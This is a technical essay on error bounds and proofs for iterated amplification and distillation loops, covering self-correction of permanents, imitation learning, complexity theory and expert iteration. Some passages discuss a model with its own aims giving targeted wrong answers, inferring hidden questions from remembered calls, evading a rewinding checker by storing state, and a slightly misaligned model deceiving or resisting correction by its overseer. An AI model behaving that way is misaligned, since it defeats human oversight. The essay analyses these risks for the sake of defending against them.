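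H can also keep only the answers that a verifier accepts. Aksu shows that this multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the verifier's chance of accepting a right answer divided by its chance of accepting a wrong one. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones turns odds of 99 to 1 into 891 to 1. The formula assumes that, among wrong answers, the verifier's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. A model that checks its own work may well break this assumption by accepting the mistakes it tends to make.

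### Subquestions that training did not cover

The recurrence also assumes that X_i is as accurate on H's subquestions as on the questions in its training. Suppose instead that some subquestions come up as much as c times as often in H's work as they did in training. In the worst case, all of X_i's mistakes fall on those subquestions, and the recurrence becomes

ε_{i+1} ≤ bcε_i + η.

If H asks something that training never included, no value of c is large enough, and there is no bound at all.

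For example, if the training questions cover 1 to 63 shuffles evenly, H's subquestions all involve 31 shuffles or fewer, and each number of shuffles comes up about twice as often as in training. If c were 2 in every round, the guarantee would run out in the sixth round instead of the tenth. The developers can avoid this by spreading the questions in round i evenly up to 2ⁱ⁺¹ − 1 shuffles, the most that X_i should be able to handle. H's subquestions in the next round will then cover the same range evenly.

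With a human overseer, nobody knows the right mix of questions in advance. H's second subquestion may depend on the first reply, so one bad reply can lead to questions that would otherwise never come up. Researchers have studied this effect in imitation learning, where a program learns to act as a demonstrator does. A program trained only on a careful driver's behavior has no examples of how to recover from a skid. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that an imitator with error rate ε in the demonstrator's situations has an error of at most T²ε over T steps of its own, as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda recount in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). For 100 steps and an ε of 0.1%, that bound is 10. Ross and Bagnell also found a training method that reduces the bound to Tε, here 0.1, in settings where the imitator can approximately recover from a mistake.

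### What an average guarantee allows

Christiano's plan is to train the model on the questions H actually asks. During amplification, the system picks some of the calls to the model at random, works out the amplified answer to each, and trains the model on those answers. The relevant theory is online learning, in which questions arrive one at a time from any source and the learner keeps adjusting. It bounds regret, the difference between the learner's total loss and that of the best model in some comparison class.

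In an online exchange with Wei Dai, Christiano said such a bound would guarantee that, for any sequence of questions, the learner's average performance is at most slightly worse than that of the best model in the class. The bound does not assume that future questions resemble past ones. It is useful only if the class contains a model that does the job well, so someone still has to argue that the subquestions are "not too hard" for the learner.

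Dai observed that a bound on total regret does little to limit errors in any particular stretch of questions. A learner that has accumulated 1,000 less regret than the bound permits could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without violating it. Christiano agreed, adding that 1,001 attempts would guarantee one good result and would probably be a tiny part of training. Dai wondered whether developers could use up the permitted regret during training so that none was left for later. Christiano called this extremely infeasible, because they would have to know the exact bound and find every mistake the model could make.

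One catastrophic answer in a million questions barely changes a model's average performance. Christiano wrote that if training stops and people start using the model, it could perform arbitrarily badly until someone corrects it, and that after a catastrophe there is generally no chance to do so. He therefore wants to rely on average performance only for tasks where an average is enough. His main example is testing whether another model is safe. If the tester fails 10% of the time, 10% of the tests are worthless, but this does not mean that the tested model fails on 10% of inputs. Repeating the test can make up for the loss, but again only if the errors are independent, because repetition does not help when the tester always overlooks the same dangerous input.

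### A cautious imitator

Cohen and colleagues aim for a guarantee about rare events. Their imitator keeps a list of possible models of the demonstrator, with a probability for each that it updates as it watches. At each step, it gives each action the lowest probability that any of the most probable models assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. For example, if one model gives "left" probability 0.7 and "right" 0.3, and another gives each 0.5, the imitator goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with 0.3 and asks with 0.2.

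In a toy example with about half a million possible demonstrators, the imitator recommended restaurants to three clients, who would quit if the recommendations clearly did not match their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

The main theorems assume that the list includes the true model of the demonstrator, with initial probability w. A parameter α, smaller than w, controls how many models the imitator considers. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model always remains among them. Requests for help become rarer over time. If an event would be sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, it is also unlikely with the imitator in charge, apart from the small chance that the true model drops out.

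The theorem applies however bad the event is, which makes it attractive for safety, but its bound is extremely weak numerically. With two actions, w = 1/2, α = 0.1 and 100 steps, the bound is below 100% only for events that the demonstrator would cause with probability below about 10⁻⁴⁶¹.

Christiano raised a related problem in the thread on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the result. He constructed a case in which the number of requests for help must grow in proportion to 1/w, and guessed that w for a real person might be below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴. Cohen replied that such cases are implausible, because most wrong models would make obvious mistakes early and drop out quickly.

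A commenter objected that the theorem limits the drift in one act of imitation, whereas IDA has many. In each round the demonstrator is a new composite of H and the latest model, so the next model can reproduce any earlier drift and add its own. Cohen answered that the bounds should chain together but would definitely grow. Another participant suggested treating IDA as one longer period of imitation and making the learner more cautious, and said the downside would be limited. With the published formula, the bounds grow so fast that a useful bound after two rounds of the example above would require an original probability of 10 to the power of −m, where m has more than 150 digits.

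In the same *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* thread, Christiano wrote that he expected the number of requests to grow at least as fast as 1/r if the chance of catastrophe is to stay within a factor of 1 + r of the demonstrator's. A better formula might not avoid this growth. For an HCH tree with N copies, r may have to be about 1/N, and N doubles with every round. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) disputes several arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction. In IDA, though, only the first model imitates a human working alone.

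### Small errors instead of rare ones

So far we have treated each answer as either right or wrong. When answers are quantities, a model can be slightly wrong on every question, and the final error depends on whether later steps enlarge the earlier ones. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) analyse this in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* for a model that reasons in K steps, where a fixed rule builds each new question from the earlier questions and answers. In one of their examples, the model works out 7 × 26 by finding 7 × 2 = 14, then 10 × 14 = 140, then 7 × 6 = 42, and then 140 + 42 = 182. If it gives 15 for 7 × 2, the final answer is off by 10, whereas giving 43 for 7 × 6 puts it off by only 1.

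Let d be the largest distance between the model's answer and the right one on any question. Let φ limit how far the model's answer can move when the question moves by one unit, and let δ limit how far the next question can move when all the earlier questions and answers move by one unit. If we measure the final error as a distance, then following the model's own chain of steps instead of the correct one changes the final answer by at most

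φδ · (1 + φδ + (φδ)² + … + (φδ)ᴷ⁻²) · d.

The sum in brackets is the amplification factor. The formula holds when φ ≥ 1 or δ ≤ 1. For K = 11 and d = 0.01 it gives:

| φδ | Amplification factor | Largest possible drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1,023 | 20.5 |

So the drift can stay bounded, grow in proportion to K, or grow exponentially. If φ < 1 and δ > 1, the drift can grow exponentially even when φδ < 1, because an error can pass from question to question without going through the model. The total error also includes the model's own error on the correct final question, which may be large if that question is unlike those in training.

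Zhang and colleagues prove that no better general bound exists under these conditions. They also show that the conditions are necessary. If the model, the rule or the measure of error can react sharply to tiny changes, the drift can be as large as the measure allows, even for a model that is almost exactly right everywhere.

The theorem is about one fixed model that answers a chain of questions, so it does not cover repeated distillation. It also helps little with the shuffle problem, where the natural distance between two answers is 0 if they agree and 1 if they do not. A single wrong answer to any question therefore makes d equal to 1. This recurrence handles small errors that may occur on every question, unlike the earlier one, which allows answers to be completely wrong as long as this happens rarely.

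### Carrying alignment forward by induction

The informal safety argument for IDA is also an induction: H is aligned, and an aligned model helps H train another aligned model, so every model in the series is aligned. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong objects that systems are usually aligned only for certain tasks and at certain levels of power. For example, a spam filter is harmless as long as it cannot affect which messages people send. It may be possible to prove that X_{i+1} is as safe as X_i on the old tasks with the old options, but the proof does not extend to the new tasks and options that X_{i+1} will have.

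A commenter on a later post by Armstrong gave the example of an AI that starts out using one watt of power and uses ten times as much after each round. For several rounds nobody has a reason to object, because the models look harmless while they still use little power, but after ten rounds the AI uses 10 gigawatts.

According to Armstrong, Christiano replied with a stronger definition. An aligned agent takes no unaligned actions, and it also judges a more capable agent's decisions in a way that preserves alignment, including the more capable agent's ability to pass it on. Armstrong accepts that this makes the induction valid but finds the property much less intuitive. H would have to ensure that the first model had this property, along with everything it implies about all later models.

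Another commenter added that the process can fail even if each step is reliable. If each step preserves alignment with probability 99.9%, a thousand independent steps all succeed only 37% of the time. Smaller steps make it easier for one model to judge the next, but the process then needs more of them.

Dai defended the proposal by appealing to corrigibility, the disposition to help the user and keep the user in control. A model with slightly wrong values may have a reason to deceive H or resist correction, but a slightly imperfect corrigible model would still tend to seek correction from H, so corrigibility might repair itself from round to round. If so, small departures from it would shrink as long as they stayed below a threshold, as error rates do under independent majority voting. Dai warned that this self-repair may be illusory, and that corrigibility may be as hard to learn and as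 sensitive to errors as human values. Armstrong was also doubtful, having repeatedly failed to make strong forms of corrigibility work.

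## A family of problems where the whole loop can be proved correct

One version of the shuffle problem meets all five conditions for a proof without further assumptions. It uses one fixed shuffle of 64 cards, and the model is a lookup table with a cell for every pair (k, x). Distillation writes each amplified answer into its cell. Five rounds cover up to 63 shuffles, as before, and a sixth adds 64, which H splits into 32 and 32. The halving rule is an identity and the table copies answers perfectly, so all 64 × 64 = 4,096 answers are right, even though H never looked up more than three shuffles for one question.

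Programmers call this method dynamic programming. A program solves the small cases, stores the answers, and uses them to solve the larger cases. Christiano and colleagues describe expert iteration and its relatives as dynamic programming with neural networks in place of lookup tables. The replacement matters because a table cannot generalize. There are about 10⁸⁹ ways to shuffle 64 cards, and a table for one shuffle doesn't help with the others.

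### A huge deck and a hundred examples

A better learner can handle questions that never came up in training, and for some shuffles this still requires no assumptions. The following example is a simple exercise, not a published theorem. In a deck of 2¹⁰⁰ cards, 100 bits describe each position. A shuffle σ is linear if each bit of a card's new position is 1 exactly when an odd number of certain bits in its old position are 1. A linear shuffle satisfies σ(x ⊕ y) = σ(x) ⊕ σ(y), where x ⊕ y is the string that has a 1 exactly where x and y differ. Repeating the shuffle any number of times preserves this property. Given where 2ʲ shuffles take the 100 strings that contain a single 1, the learner can therefore combine those answers with ⊕ to get the answer for any other string.

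In the first round, H looks up two shuffles for each of these 100 strings. In every later round, it instead makes two calls to the model for each string, with each call covering half of the shuffles. After 100 rounds and fewer than 20,000 calls, the model gives the right answer for 2¹⁰⁰ shuffles from each of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) starting positions. H could not have answered such a question with two lookups. The work required grows only polynomially with the number of bits, so the answer to the possibility question is yes.

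This success is modest because a programmer who knew that the shuffle was linear could write it as a matrix and square the matrix 100 times, which is all the loop does. A more interesting example needs a problem with no known fast method.

### The permanent

The permanent of an n-by-n matrix A is a sum of products. Each product takes one entry from every row, with no two from the same column, and the sum runs over all the ways π of doing this:

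per(A) = Σ_π a₁,π(1) · a₂,π(2) · … · aₙ,π(n).

For a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. The permanent has the same formula as the determinant, but with every minus sign changed to a plus. If the rows stand for workers, the columns stand for jobs, and each entry is 1 when the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job that they can do.

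We do all the arithmetic modulo a prime p, keeping only remainders after division by p. The numbers 0 to p − 1 then form a finite field, so we can divide by anything except zero. This loses little information, since we can recover the count from its remainders for several primes. With ten workers, the count is at most 10! = 3,628,800, and the six primes from 13 to 31 are enough.

The sum has n! terms. The determinant has just as many, but it can be computed with a well-known polynomial-time method. No such method is known for the permanent. Leslie Valiant proved that a polynomial-time method for the permanent could also be used to count the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. These counting problems form the class #P.

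H can break up the problem by expanding along the first row. Write Aⱼ for the matrix that remains after deleting the first row and the j-th column of A. Then

per(A) = a₁₁ · per(A₁) + a₁₂ · per(A₂) + … + a₁ₙ · per(Aₙ).

H asks the model for n permanents of size n − 1, multiplies each by one entry, and adds up the results. The permanent is therefore downward self-reducible, meaning that answers to smaller instances are enough to solve a larger one quickly. Every chain of subquestions ends at a 1-by-1 matrix, whose permanent is its only entry, so a perfect loop computes permanents of size n correctly by round n. If the entries of A are uniformly random, the entries of each Aⱼ are too, so training on random matrices of every size covers the subquestions H will ask.

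Imperfect distillation would quickly break this guarantee, because the answer for an n-by-n matrix relies on n answers for smaller matrices. If distillation adds a 0.5% error at each size, the error bound reaches 43% for 5-by-5 matrices and exceeds 100% for 6-by-6.

### Repairing the model's answers

The permanent has a second property that stops this growth. Lecture notes by Sudan, Redlich and Saraf trace the method to Beaver and Feigenbaum and to Lipton, who asked how to compute a polynomial on every input with an algorithm that works only on random ones. To find per(A) with an unreliable model, H does the following:

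1. Choose a matrix R whose entries are uniformly random.
2. Ask the model for the permanents of A + R, A + 2R, and so on up to A + (n + 1)R.
3. Treat the replies as values of the function g(t) = per(A + tR), and work out g(0), which is per(A).

The third step is possible because g is a polynomial. Each entry of A + tR has the form a + tr, and each term of the permanent multiplies n such entries, so g has degree at most n. Its values at n + 1 points determine it completely, and the value at zero is

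g(0) = Σ (−1)ᵗ⁺¹ · C(n + 1, t) · g(t), for t from 1 to n + 1,

where C(n + 1, t) is the number of ways to choose t things out of n + 1. The prime p must be at least n + 2, so that the points are distinct and none of them is zero.

For example, let p = 7 and let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). Its permanent is 4 + 6 = 10, or 3 modulo 7. Suppose R has rows (2, 1) and (1, 5). Modulo 7, the permanents of A + R, A + 2R and A + 3R are 4, 6 and 2. The formula gives 3 · 4 − 3 · 6 + 2 = −4, which is also 3 modulo 7, so H finds the permanent of A without asking about A itself.

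Because R is uniformly random, each matrix A + tR is also uniformly random when considered alone, whatever A is. A problem is random self-reducible if answers to such random instances are enough to solve every instance. Suppose the model for 10-by-10 matrices is wrong on 0.5% of them. H makes 11 calls, each with a 0.5% chance of a wrong reply, so the chance that any reply is wrong is at most 5.5%. If H repeats the procedure 15 times with a new R each time and takes the majority answer, the result is wrong less than once in a million. Unlike votes among copies of a language model, these repetitions fail independently, even if the model is deterministic and always makes the same mistakes, because H supplies the randomness.

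The guarantee holds for every matrix A. Even if the wrong answers were concentrated on the matrices people care about, H would still get those right, because its calls do not favour them. So a model with its own aims could not do harm by deliberately giving a wrong answer for one chosen matrix. To break the guarantee when H makes 11 calls, it would have to be wrong on at least 1/22 of all matrices, or about 4.5%.

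However, H must keep the calls separate. Any two of the matrices are enough to recover A (for example, A = 2(A + R) − (A + 2R)), so a model that remembered its earlier calls could work out the real question and choose its replies accordingly. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use the same precaution in a different setting in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. Their checker restores an AI model to a saved state before each new question, so no reply can depend on the other questions. They warn that the guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere the checker does not restore.

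Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld turned this kind of repair into a general theory of self-correcting programs. As *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) recounts, they showed that for any random self-reducible function, a self-corrector can turn a program that is right on most inputs into one that is right on every input with high probability. The corrector can do this by running the program, without reading its code. The theorem takes the mostly correct program as given and does not involve training.

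*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) studies whether the idea could remove backdoors from trained models without finding them first. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that makes a generally accurate model fail on particular inputs. The paper's introductory example is a program for addition modulo n that gives arbitrary wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, a wrapper picks a random u, uses the program to find x + u and y − u, and uses it again to add the two results. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the majority answer makes errors very rare.

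The wrapper in this example relies on the faults being scattered at random. Its last addition always involves two numbers with the same sum as x and y, whatever u is. If the program were wrong on every pair with one particular sum, a fraction 1/n of all pairs, the wrapper would fail on every one of those pairs. The permanent's repair avoids this problem because each of its calls uses a matrix drawn uniformly from all matrices.

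### Testing a new model without an answer key

Repair works only if the new model is right on most inputs. H has no table of correct permanents to check it against, but can compare it with the expansion. To test a 10-by-10 model, H picks a random matrix, asks the model for its permanent, and separately computes the expansion from ten 9-by-9 permanents, using repaired answers from the previous round. If the model is wrong on at least 0.5% of matrices, the chance that it matches correct expansions on 2,757 random matrices in a row is less than one in a million.

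Each repaired 9-by-9 answer takes 15 repetitions of 10 calls, so the test needs about 4 million calls to the old model. Occasionally a repaired answer will be wrong. This will usually make H reject a good model, and H can then train or test again.

A model can agree with the expansion at every size and still be wrong if nothing fixes the answers for the smallest case. For example, a model that doubled every permanent would agree with the expansion, because doubling all the smaller permanents doubles the sum. If H also relied on the model for 1-by-1 matrices, this model would be a spurious fixed point. But H reads those permanents directly, so the doubled answers fail the test for 2-by-2 matrices. Any model that passes the test at each size in turn is right on most inputs of each size.

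The theory of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld pairs a tester with a corrector. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) summarizes the procedure, in which the user first tests a program and corrects it only if it passes. The user chooses how small to make the failure probability of both the tester and the corrector.

A stronger kind of test can check a single answer. Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced instance checkers, which check a program's answer to one question by using its answers to others. If the program is right everywhere, the checker outputs the right answer. However faulty the program is, the checker outputs either the right answer or "fail" with probability at least 3/4, which repetition can increase. Trevisan and Vadhan note in *Pseudorandomness and Average-Case Complexity via Uniform Reductions* that earlier work on interactive proofs gives instance checkers for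 the hardest problems in PSPACE and EXP.

Given a list of programs, at least one of them correct, one can run the checker with each in turn and accept the first output that is not "fail". This finds a right answer without an answer key, but someone still has to produce a list that contains a correct program. The loop cannot easily do so for the hardest problems in EXP. A downward self-reducible problem is always in PSPACE, since its chains of subquestions are only polynomially long. Unless PSPACE equals EXP, the hardest problems in EXP therefore have no decomposition of this kind, so it can be possible to check answers to a problem even when training by decomposition is impossible.

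### The full induction

*Constructing Hard Functions from Learning Algorithms* (Klivans, Kothari and Oliveira, 2013) combines these pieces in a complete proof. The paper predates IDA by several years, so reading its algorithm as an IDA loop is an interpretation, though the parts correspond closely. The theorem covers any yes-or-no problem that is both downward self-reducible and self-correctable. The permanent qualifies if each question is about one binary digit of the answer.

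The model is a circuit, a network of simple logic gates, whose size limits its complexity. The learner can get the correct answer to any question it chooses. If some circuit of size s answers all questions of the given length correctly, the learner must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a program that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of them. This is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning with uniformly random questions and the added ability to choose examples.

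The loop starts with a table of answers for some small fixed size. For each larger size k it does three things:

1. The learner asks questions of size k, and H answers them by decomposition, using the repaired program for size k − 1. This is amplification.
2. The learner outputs a new program for size k, which is right on most questions. This is distillation.
3. Self-correction and a majority vote turn the new program into one that is wrong with probability at most γ on any given question.

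In the proof, γ is small enough that all the answers H gives the learner in one stage are right, except with probability 1/(20n), where n is the final size. The learner itself fails with probability at most 1/(20n). So each stage fails with probability at most 1/(10n), and the chance that at least one of the n stages fails is at most 10%. Errors do not multiply because each stage's program is repaired before the next stage uses it. Making γ smaller requires few extra votes, since the number of votes grows only with the logarithm of 1/γ.

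The running time stays manageable for a different reason. The program for size k never calls the programs for smaller sizes. Without distillation, a 10-by-10 permanent would need ten 9-by-9 permanents, each of which would need nine 8-by-8 ones, and so on, for millions of calls in all. Distillation avoids these calls, so the time to compute an answer depends on how long the learner's latest program takes to run, and the whole loop takes time polynomial in the learner's running time.

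So either no circuit of size s solves the problem, or the loop solves every instance with high probability. In the second case, an overseer that can only expand a matrix along one row and combine the model's replies gets correct permanents for matrices of any size, without having seen a correct answer for a large one.

### A learner that searches every circuit

The theorem needs a learner, and one exists if we ignore the cost of computation. It collects enough random examples and then searches through all circuits of size s for one that agrees with every example. A circuit with an error of ε or more is very unlikely to survive this. The number of examples it needs is about

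(s + log(1/δ)) / ε.

If a million bits can describe each circuit, and we allow an error of 0.5% and a 0.1% chance of failure, this is about 200 million examples. That is a realistic amount of data, but there would be 2^1,000,000 circuits to search through.

Christiano's imaginary optimization box would make this search fast. Given the function that scores a circuit by how many examples it gets right, the box would return a circuit that fits them all. So if polynomial-size circuits for the permanent exist, the loop with the box provably finds them in polynomial time. This follows directly from the 2013 proof, although neither Christiano nor Klivans and his co-authors draw this conclusion. The loop matters even with the box because, as far as anyone knows, being able to search for solutions is not enough to count them exactly.

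Klivans and colleagues prove a similar result for all of PSPACE. If every problem in PSPACE has circuits of polynomial size, then a randomized polynomial-time algorithm with an oracle for NP can solve all of them. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short, easily checked proofs, and an oracle for NP is an imaginary device that answers any such question in one step. The result was already known, but they prove it by running the loop with the search learner, using the oracle to find the circuits.

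### From permanents to everything in PSPACE

To reach all of PSPACE, the proof needs a problem that is among the hardest in the class and has both kinds of self-reducibility. Trevisan and Vadhan construct one without relying on any unproved assumption. They start from quantified formulas, such as "there is an x₁ such that for all x₂ there is an x₃ such that …", where each variable is true or false. Deciding whether such a formula is true is one of the hardest problems in PSPACE.

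The statement is easy to decompose, because setting its first variable to false and then to true gives two shorter statements to ask about. But this version has no known repair procedure. Standard methods can turn a hard problem into a polynomial that self-correction can repair, but the result need not be downward self-reducible.

Trevisan and Vadhan get both properties by replacing the statement with a sequence of polynomials over a large finite field. Let f₀ and f₁ be the values of one polynomial in the sequence when the next variable is 0 and when it is 1. The polynomial before it then follows from one of three rules:

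- For "for all", multiply the values: f₀ · f₁.
- For "there is", compute 1 − (1 − f₀)(1 − f₁).
- To keep the degree low, replace the dependence on some variable x by a straight line, x · f₁ + (1 − x) · f₀.

When the variables are 0 or 1, the first two rules agree with ordinary logic, and the third changes nothing. H therefore needs only two calls per step, as in the shuffle problem, and the number of steps is polynomial. Without the third rule, each quantifier could double the degree, and interpolation would need exponentially many points.

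The polynomials still depend on the statement, but the learner needs a single function for each input size. Trevisan and Vadhan solve this with a universal statement that has 2n² extra variables. These act as switches that specify which variables appear in which clause, so the right settings turn the universal statement into any particular statement of that size. Klivans and colleagues add that with stronger error-correcting methods, the self-corrector for a problem of this kind can tolerate a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs, whatever the input size.

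### Why complexity theorists study the loop

These theorems come from research on whether algorithms need random numbers, not from research on training. BPP is the class of problems that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Impagliazzo and Wigderson's *Randomness vs. time* (1998) assumes only that BPP and EXP differ. It proves that, for infinitely many input sizes, a deterministic algorithm can then solve any problem in BPP on almost every input in less than exponential time.

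As Trevisan and Vadhan explain, the loop appears inside a proof by contradiction. Impagliazzo and Wigderson use a hard function to generate bits that look random. If an efficient program could tell these bits from truly random ones, it would also provide a learner for the function, so Impagliazzo and Wigderson do not have to assume that a learner exists. For a downward self-reducible function such as the permanent, the learner could then work up from small inputs to large ones, so the function would not be hard after all.

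Fortnow and Klivans, in *Efficient Learning Algorithms Yield Circuit Lower Bounds*, prove that if some class of circuits has an efficient PAC learner, then a randomized algorithm can solve, in exponential time, some problem that no polynomial-size circuit in the class can solve. The 2013 theorem gives a short way to see why. If some problem in PSPACE has no polynomial-size circuits in the class, it is the problem we need. Otherwise, the loop solves everything in PSPACE in randomized polynomial time. The same reasoning at a larger scale then lets exponential-time randomized algorithms solve everything that needs only exponential memory, including some problems that have no polynomial-size circuits. Volkovich, in *On Learning, Lower Bounds and (un)Keeping Promises*, derives stronger consequences from randomized learners.

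These results help explain why nobody has proved that the required learner exists. Fortnow and Klivans point out that their theorem applies to neural networks with one hidden layer of polynomial size. The theorem does not rule out an efficient learner for all such networks, but proving that one exists would settle one of the most challenging open problems in complexity theory.

There is a stronger reason to doubt that the loop can solve the hardest problems in PSPACE. If it solved one of them in polynomial time, the training run would itself be a randomized polynomial-time algorithm for that problem, and PSPACE would be contained in BPP, which most complexity theorists doubt. If they are right, either these problems have no small circuits or no efficient learner can find them. Similarly, an efficient loop for the permanent would give an efficient randomized algorithm for every counting problem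 in #P. The linear shuffle avoids this difficulty because its questions can be answered efficiently. The loop may still be useful for problems that have fast algorithms nobody has discovered.

### When the overseer is a person

Self-correction and testing protect the loop only against errors in distillation, so every proof here assumes that H follows a correct rule without mistakes. Suppose that H forgets the last term of each expansion. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), H then gets 4 instead of 10. The answers given by this faulty rule still form a polynomial of degree n, so when the model departs from them, self-correction brings it back to them. The tests also pass, because they compare the model with H's own expansion.

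Repairing a model's answers to questions about policy or ethics also seems hard. Every matrix with entries in the field is a valid question about permanents, so H can hide the question it cares about among random ones. Nobody knows how to express a question about a transit plan as a combination of random questions about transit plans, and complexity theorists do not expect such a method even for NP-complete problems, the hardest problems in NP. *Learning Randomized Reductions* describes a system that searches for new self-reductions automatically by running a program on random inputs, fitting equations to the results and formally verifying the equations. This might extend the family of repairable functions, but it requires a program that can be run on random inputs.

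Suppose instead that a computation is mostly mechanical but consults a person at some steps. Guan and colleagues treat the person's judgment as an oracle, which can be queried but not inspected. The classical interactive-proof theorems, which use the same polynomials as Trevisan and Vadhan, generally fail when a computation can consult an arbitrary oracle. They hold again if the checker also has a low-degree polynomial that extends the oracle's answers to the rest of a finite field. For a human judge, this would require answers to meaningless questions that lie "between" the real ones.

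Guan and colleagues avoid this by considering only robust computations, whose result stays the same if at most a share ε of the human judgments change. If the AI claims a wrong result, more than a share ε of the judgments in any list that leads to it must be wrong. The checker can therefore ask the person about a small random sample. With ε = 1%, a sample of 300 judgments misses all the wrong ones less than 5% of the time. The checker verifies the mechanical part separately, and neither check requires the AI to be honest.

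In the experiment, an image classifier stood in for the human judge in computations with up to 2²⁶ (about 67 million) oracle calls, and the checker needed a median of about 76 calls. The method checks a finished computation and does not train a model, but in an IDA loop H could use it to decide whether to trust an amplified answer before the next model learns from it. It would not help H search a million-line log for the single line that reveals an intruder, because changing one judgment there changes the answer.

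## Proofs for loops with an outside score: search, then imitation

Expert iteration, the loop behind AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, is one of the closest to IDA among loops with convergence proofs. Its amplification step is tree search. Nobody knows how to correct a wrong evaluation of a Go position the way H corrects permanents, but expert iteration can rely on the game's score instead.

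The proofs use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which a player moves between states, such as positions on a board. Each move earns a reward and leads to a new state. Each step the player has to wait for a reward multiplies its value by a discount factor γ below 1. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The true value of a state is the highest total the player can expect from there.

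### Why exact rounds converge

Suppose the model stores an estimate V(s) of the value of each state s. The simplest amplification looks one move ahead. For each possible move, H adds the reward to γ times the model's estimate for the next state, and keeps the largest sum:

(TV)(s) = max over moves a of [ r(s, a) + γ · V(sₐ) ].

Here r(s, a) is the reward for move a, and sₐ is the state it leads to. The rule T is the Bellman operator, and Christiano and colleagues describe expert iteration as closely analogous to this kind of update.

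T brings any two sets of estimates closer together. If they differ by at most d at every state, the sums for each move differ by at most γd, and so do the largest sums. T leaves the true values unchanged, so each round multiplies the model's largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce any starting error to less than 1% of its size.

This argument holds even if chains of subquestions never end. A robot could go back and forth between two rooms forever, and the fixed point would still be unique, because each step counts for less than the one before. The circular arithmetic example, where H answered 10 − s, has no such discount. An error of 1 in one answer causes an error of 1 in the other, so the errors never shrink.

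Policy iteration does more work per round. A policy is a rule that picks a move in every state. Let J_k be the values the player actually gets by following the k-th policy forever. The next policy picks the move with the largest r(s, a) + γ · J_k(sₐ), and the loop then works out the new policy's values J_{k+1} in full. Winnicki and Srikant (2023), in *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, set out the usual proof that this never makes things worse:

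1. TJ_k ≥ J_k at every state, because the old policy's move is one of the options.
2. Using the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards is therefore at least as good as using the old one throughout. The same reasoning covers two steps, three steps and so on, which gives J_{k+1} ≥ TJ_k ≥ J_k.

Since J_{k+1} lies between TJ_k and the true values, its error is also at most γ times the error of J_k.

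### The cost of imperfect training

Now let ε be the largest error that distillation adds at any state in one round. If e_i is the model's largest error after round i, value iteration (repeated use of T) gives

e_{i+1} ≤ γe_i + ε,

so in the long run the error is at most ε/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.1. In the shuffle problem, the multiplier was 2, the number of subanswers. Here the number of moves H compares makes no difference. If several numbers are each off by at most e, the largest of them is also off by at most e. But the assumption is stronger, since ε has to cover the worst state, while the earlier recurrence used the average share of wrong answers.

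A player who trusts these estimates can lose more than 0.1. With errors of up to e, a bad move can look as good as the best one while being worse by 2γe, and the player may make such a mistake at every step. Adding up the discounted losses gives the classical bound on the final loss:

2γε / (1 − γ)².

For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1.8, out of a possible total of 10. For γ = 0.99 and the same ε, it is 198, which is more than the highest possible total of 100, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

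The bound is tight. This was already known for policy iteration, and *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) shows that the same example works for value iteration. The states form an endless row. In each state except the first, the player can move down the row without penalty or stay and take a penalty, which approaches 0.18 far along the row. Each round has errors of 0.01 at two states, which are enough to make staying in one state look exactly as good as moving. A player who breaks the tie the wrong way stays there forever and loses 0.18 per step, or 1.8 in total. Ordinary training errors are unlikely to line up this badly, but a better guarantee would need an assumption that rules out such errors.

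If the player keeps the policies from all the rounds and cycles through them, newest first, the bound falls to 2γε/(1 − γ), or 0.18. Cycling through only the last ten gives a bound of 0.28. *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies* (Lesner and Scherrer, 2013) extends this result to a broader family of loops and shows that the guarantee there is tight too. The player has to store several models, whereas IDA normally keeps only the latest one.

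### Searching further ahead

A search that looks h moves ahead applies T h times, so it multiplies the error by γʰ, which is 0.59 when γ = 0.9 and h = 5. Whether this improves the whole loop depends on what the model learns from the search.

One natural design uses the search only to choose moves. The loop follows the chosen moves for m steps, then adds up the rewards and the old estimate for the state it reaches. *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) proves that, with finitely many states, such a round multiplies the error by at most γᵐ + γʰ, which can be greater than 1. The paper also gives a four-state example that reaches this bound.

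In their example, with γ = 0.9, h = 5 and m = 1, the best route from the starting state earns 1 at every step, for a total of 10. Another move earns 4.1 at once and leads to a state worth 0, which the model wrongly rates at −10. The search looks past that rating and correctly values the move at 4.1. It also values the best route at 4.1, because it counts only five rewards and the model rates everything after them at 0. If the search breaks the tie in favour of the worse move, the training target for the starting state uses the wrong rating and comes to 4.1 − 0.9 × 10 = −4.9. The error at that state then grows from 10 to 14.9 in one round.

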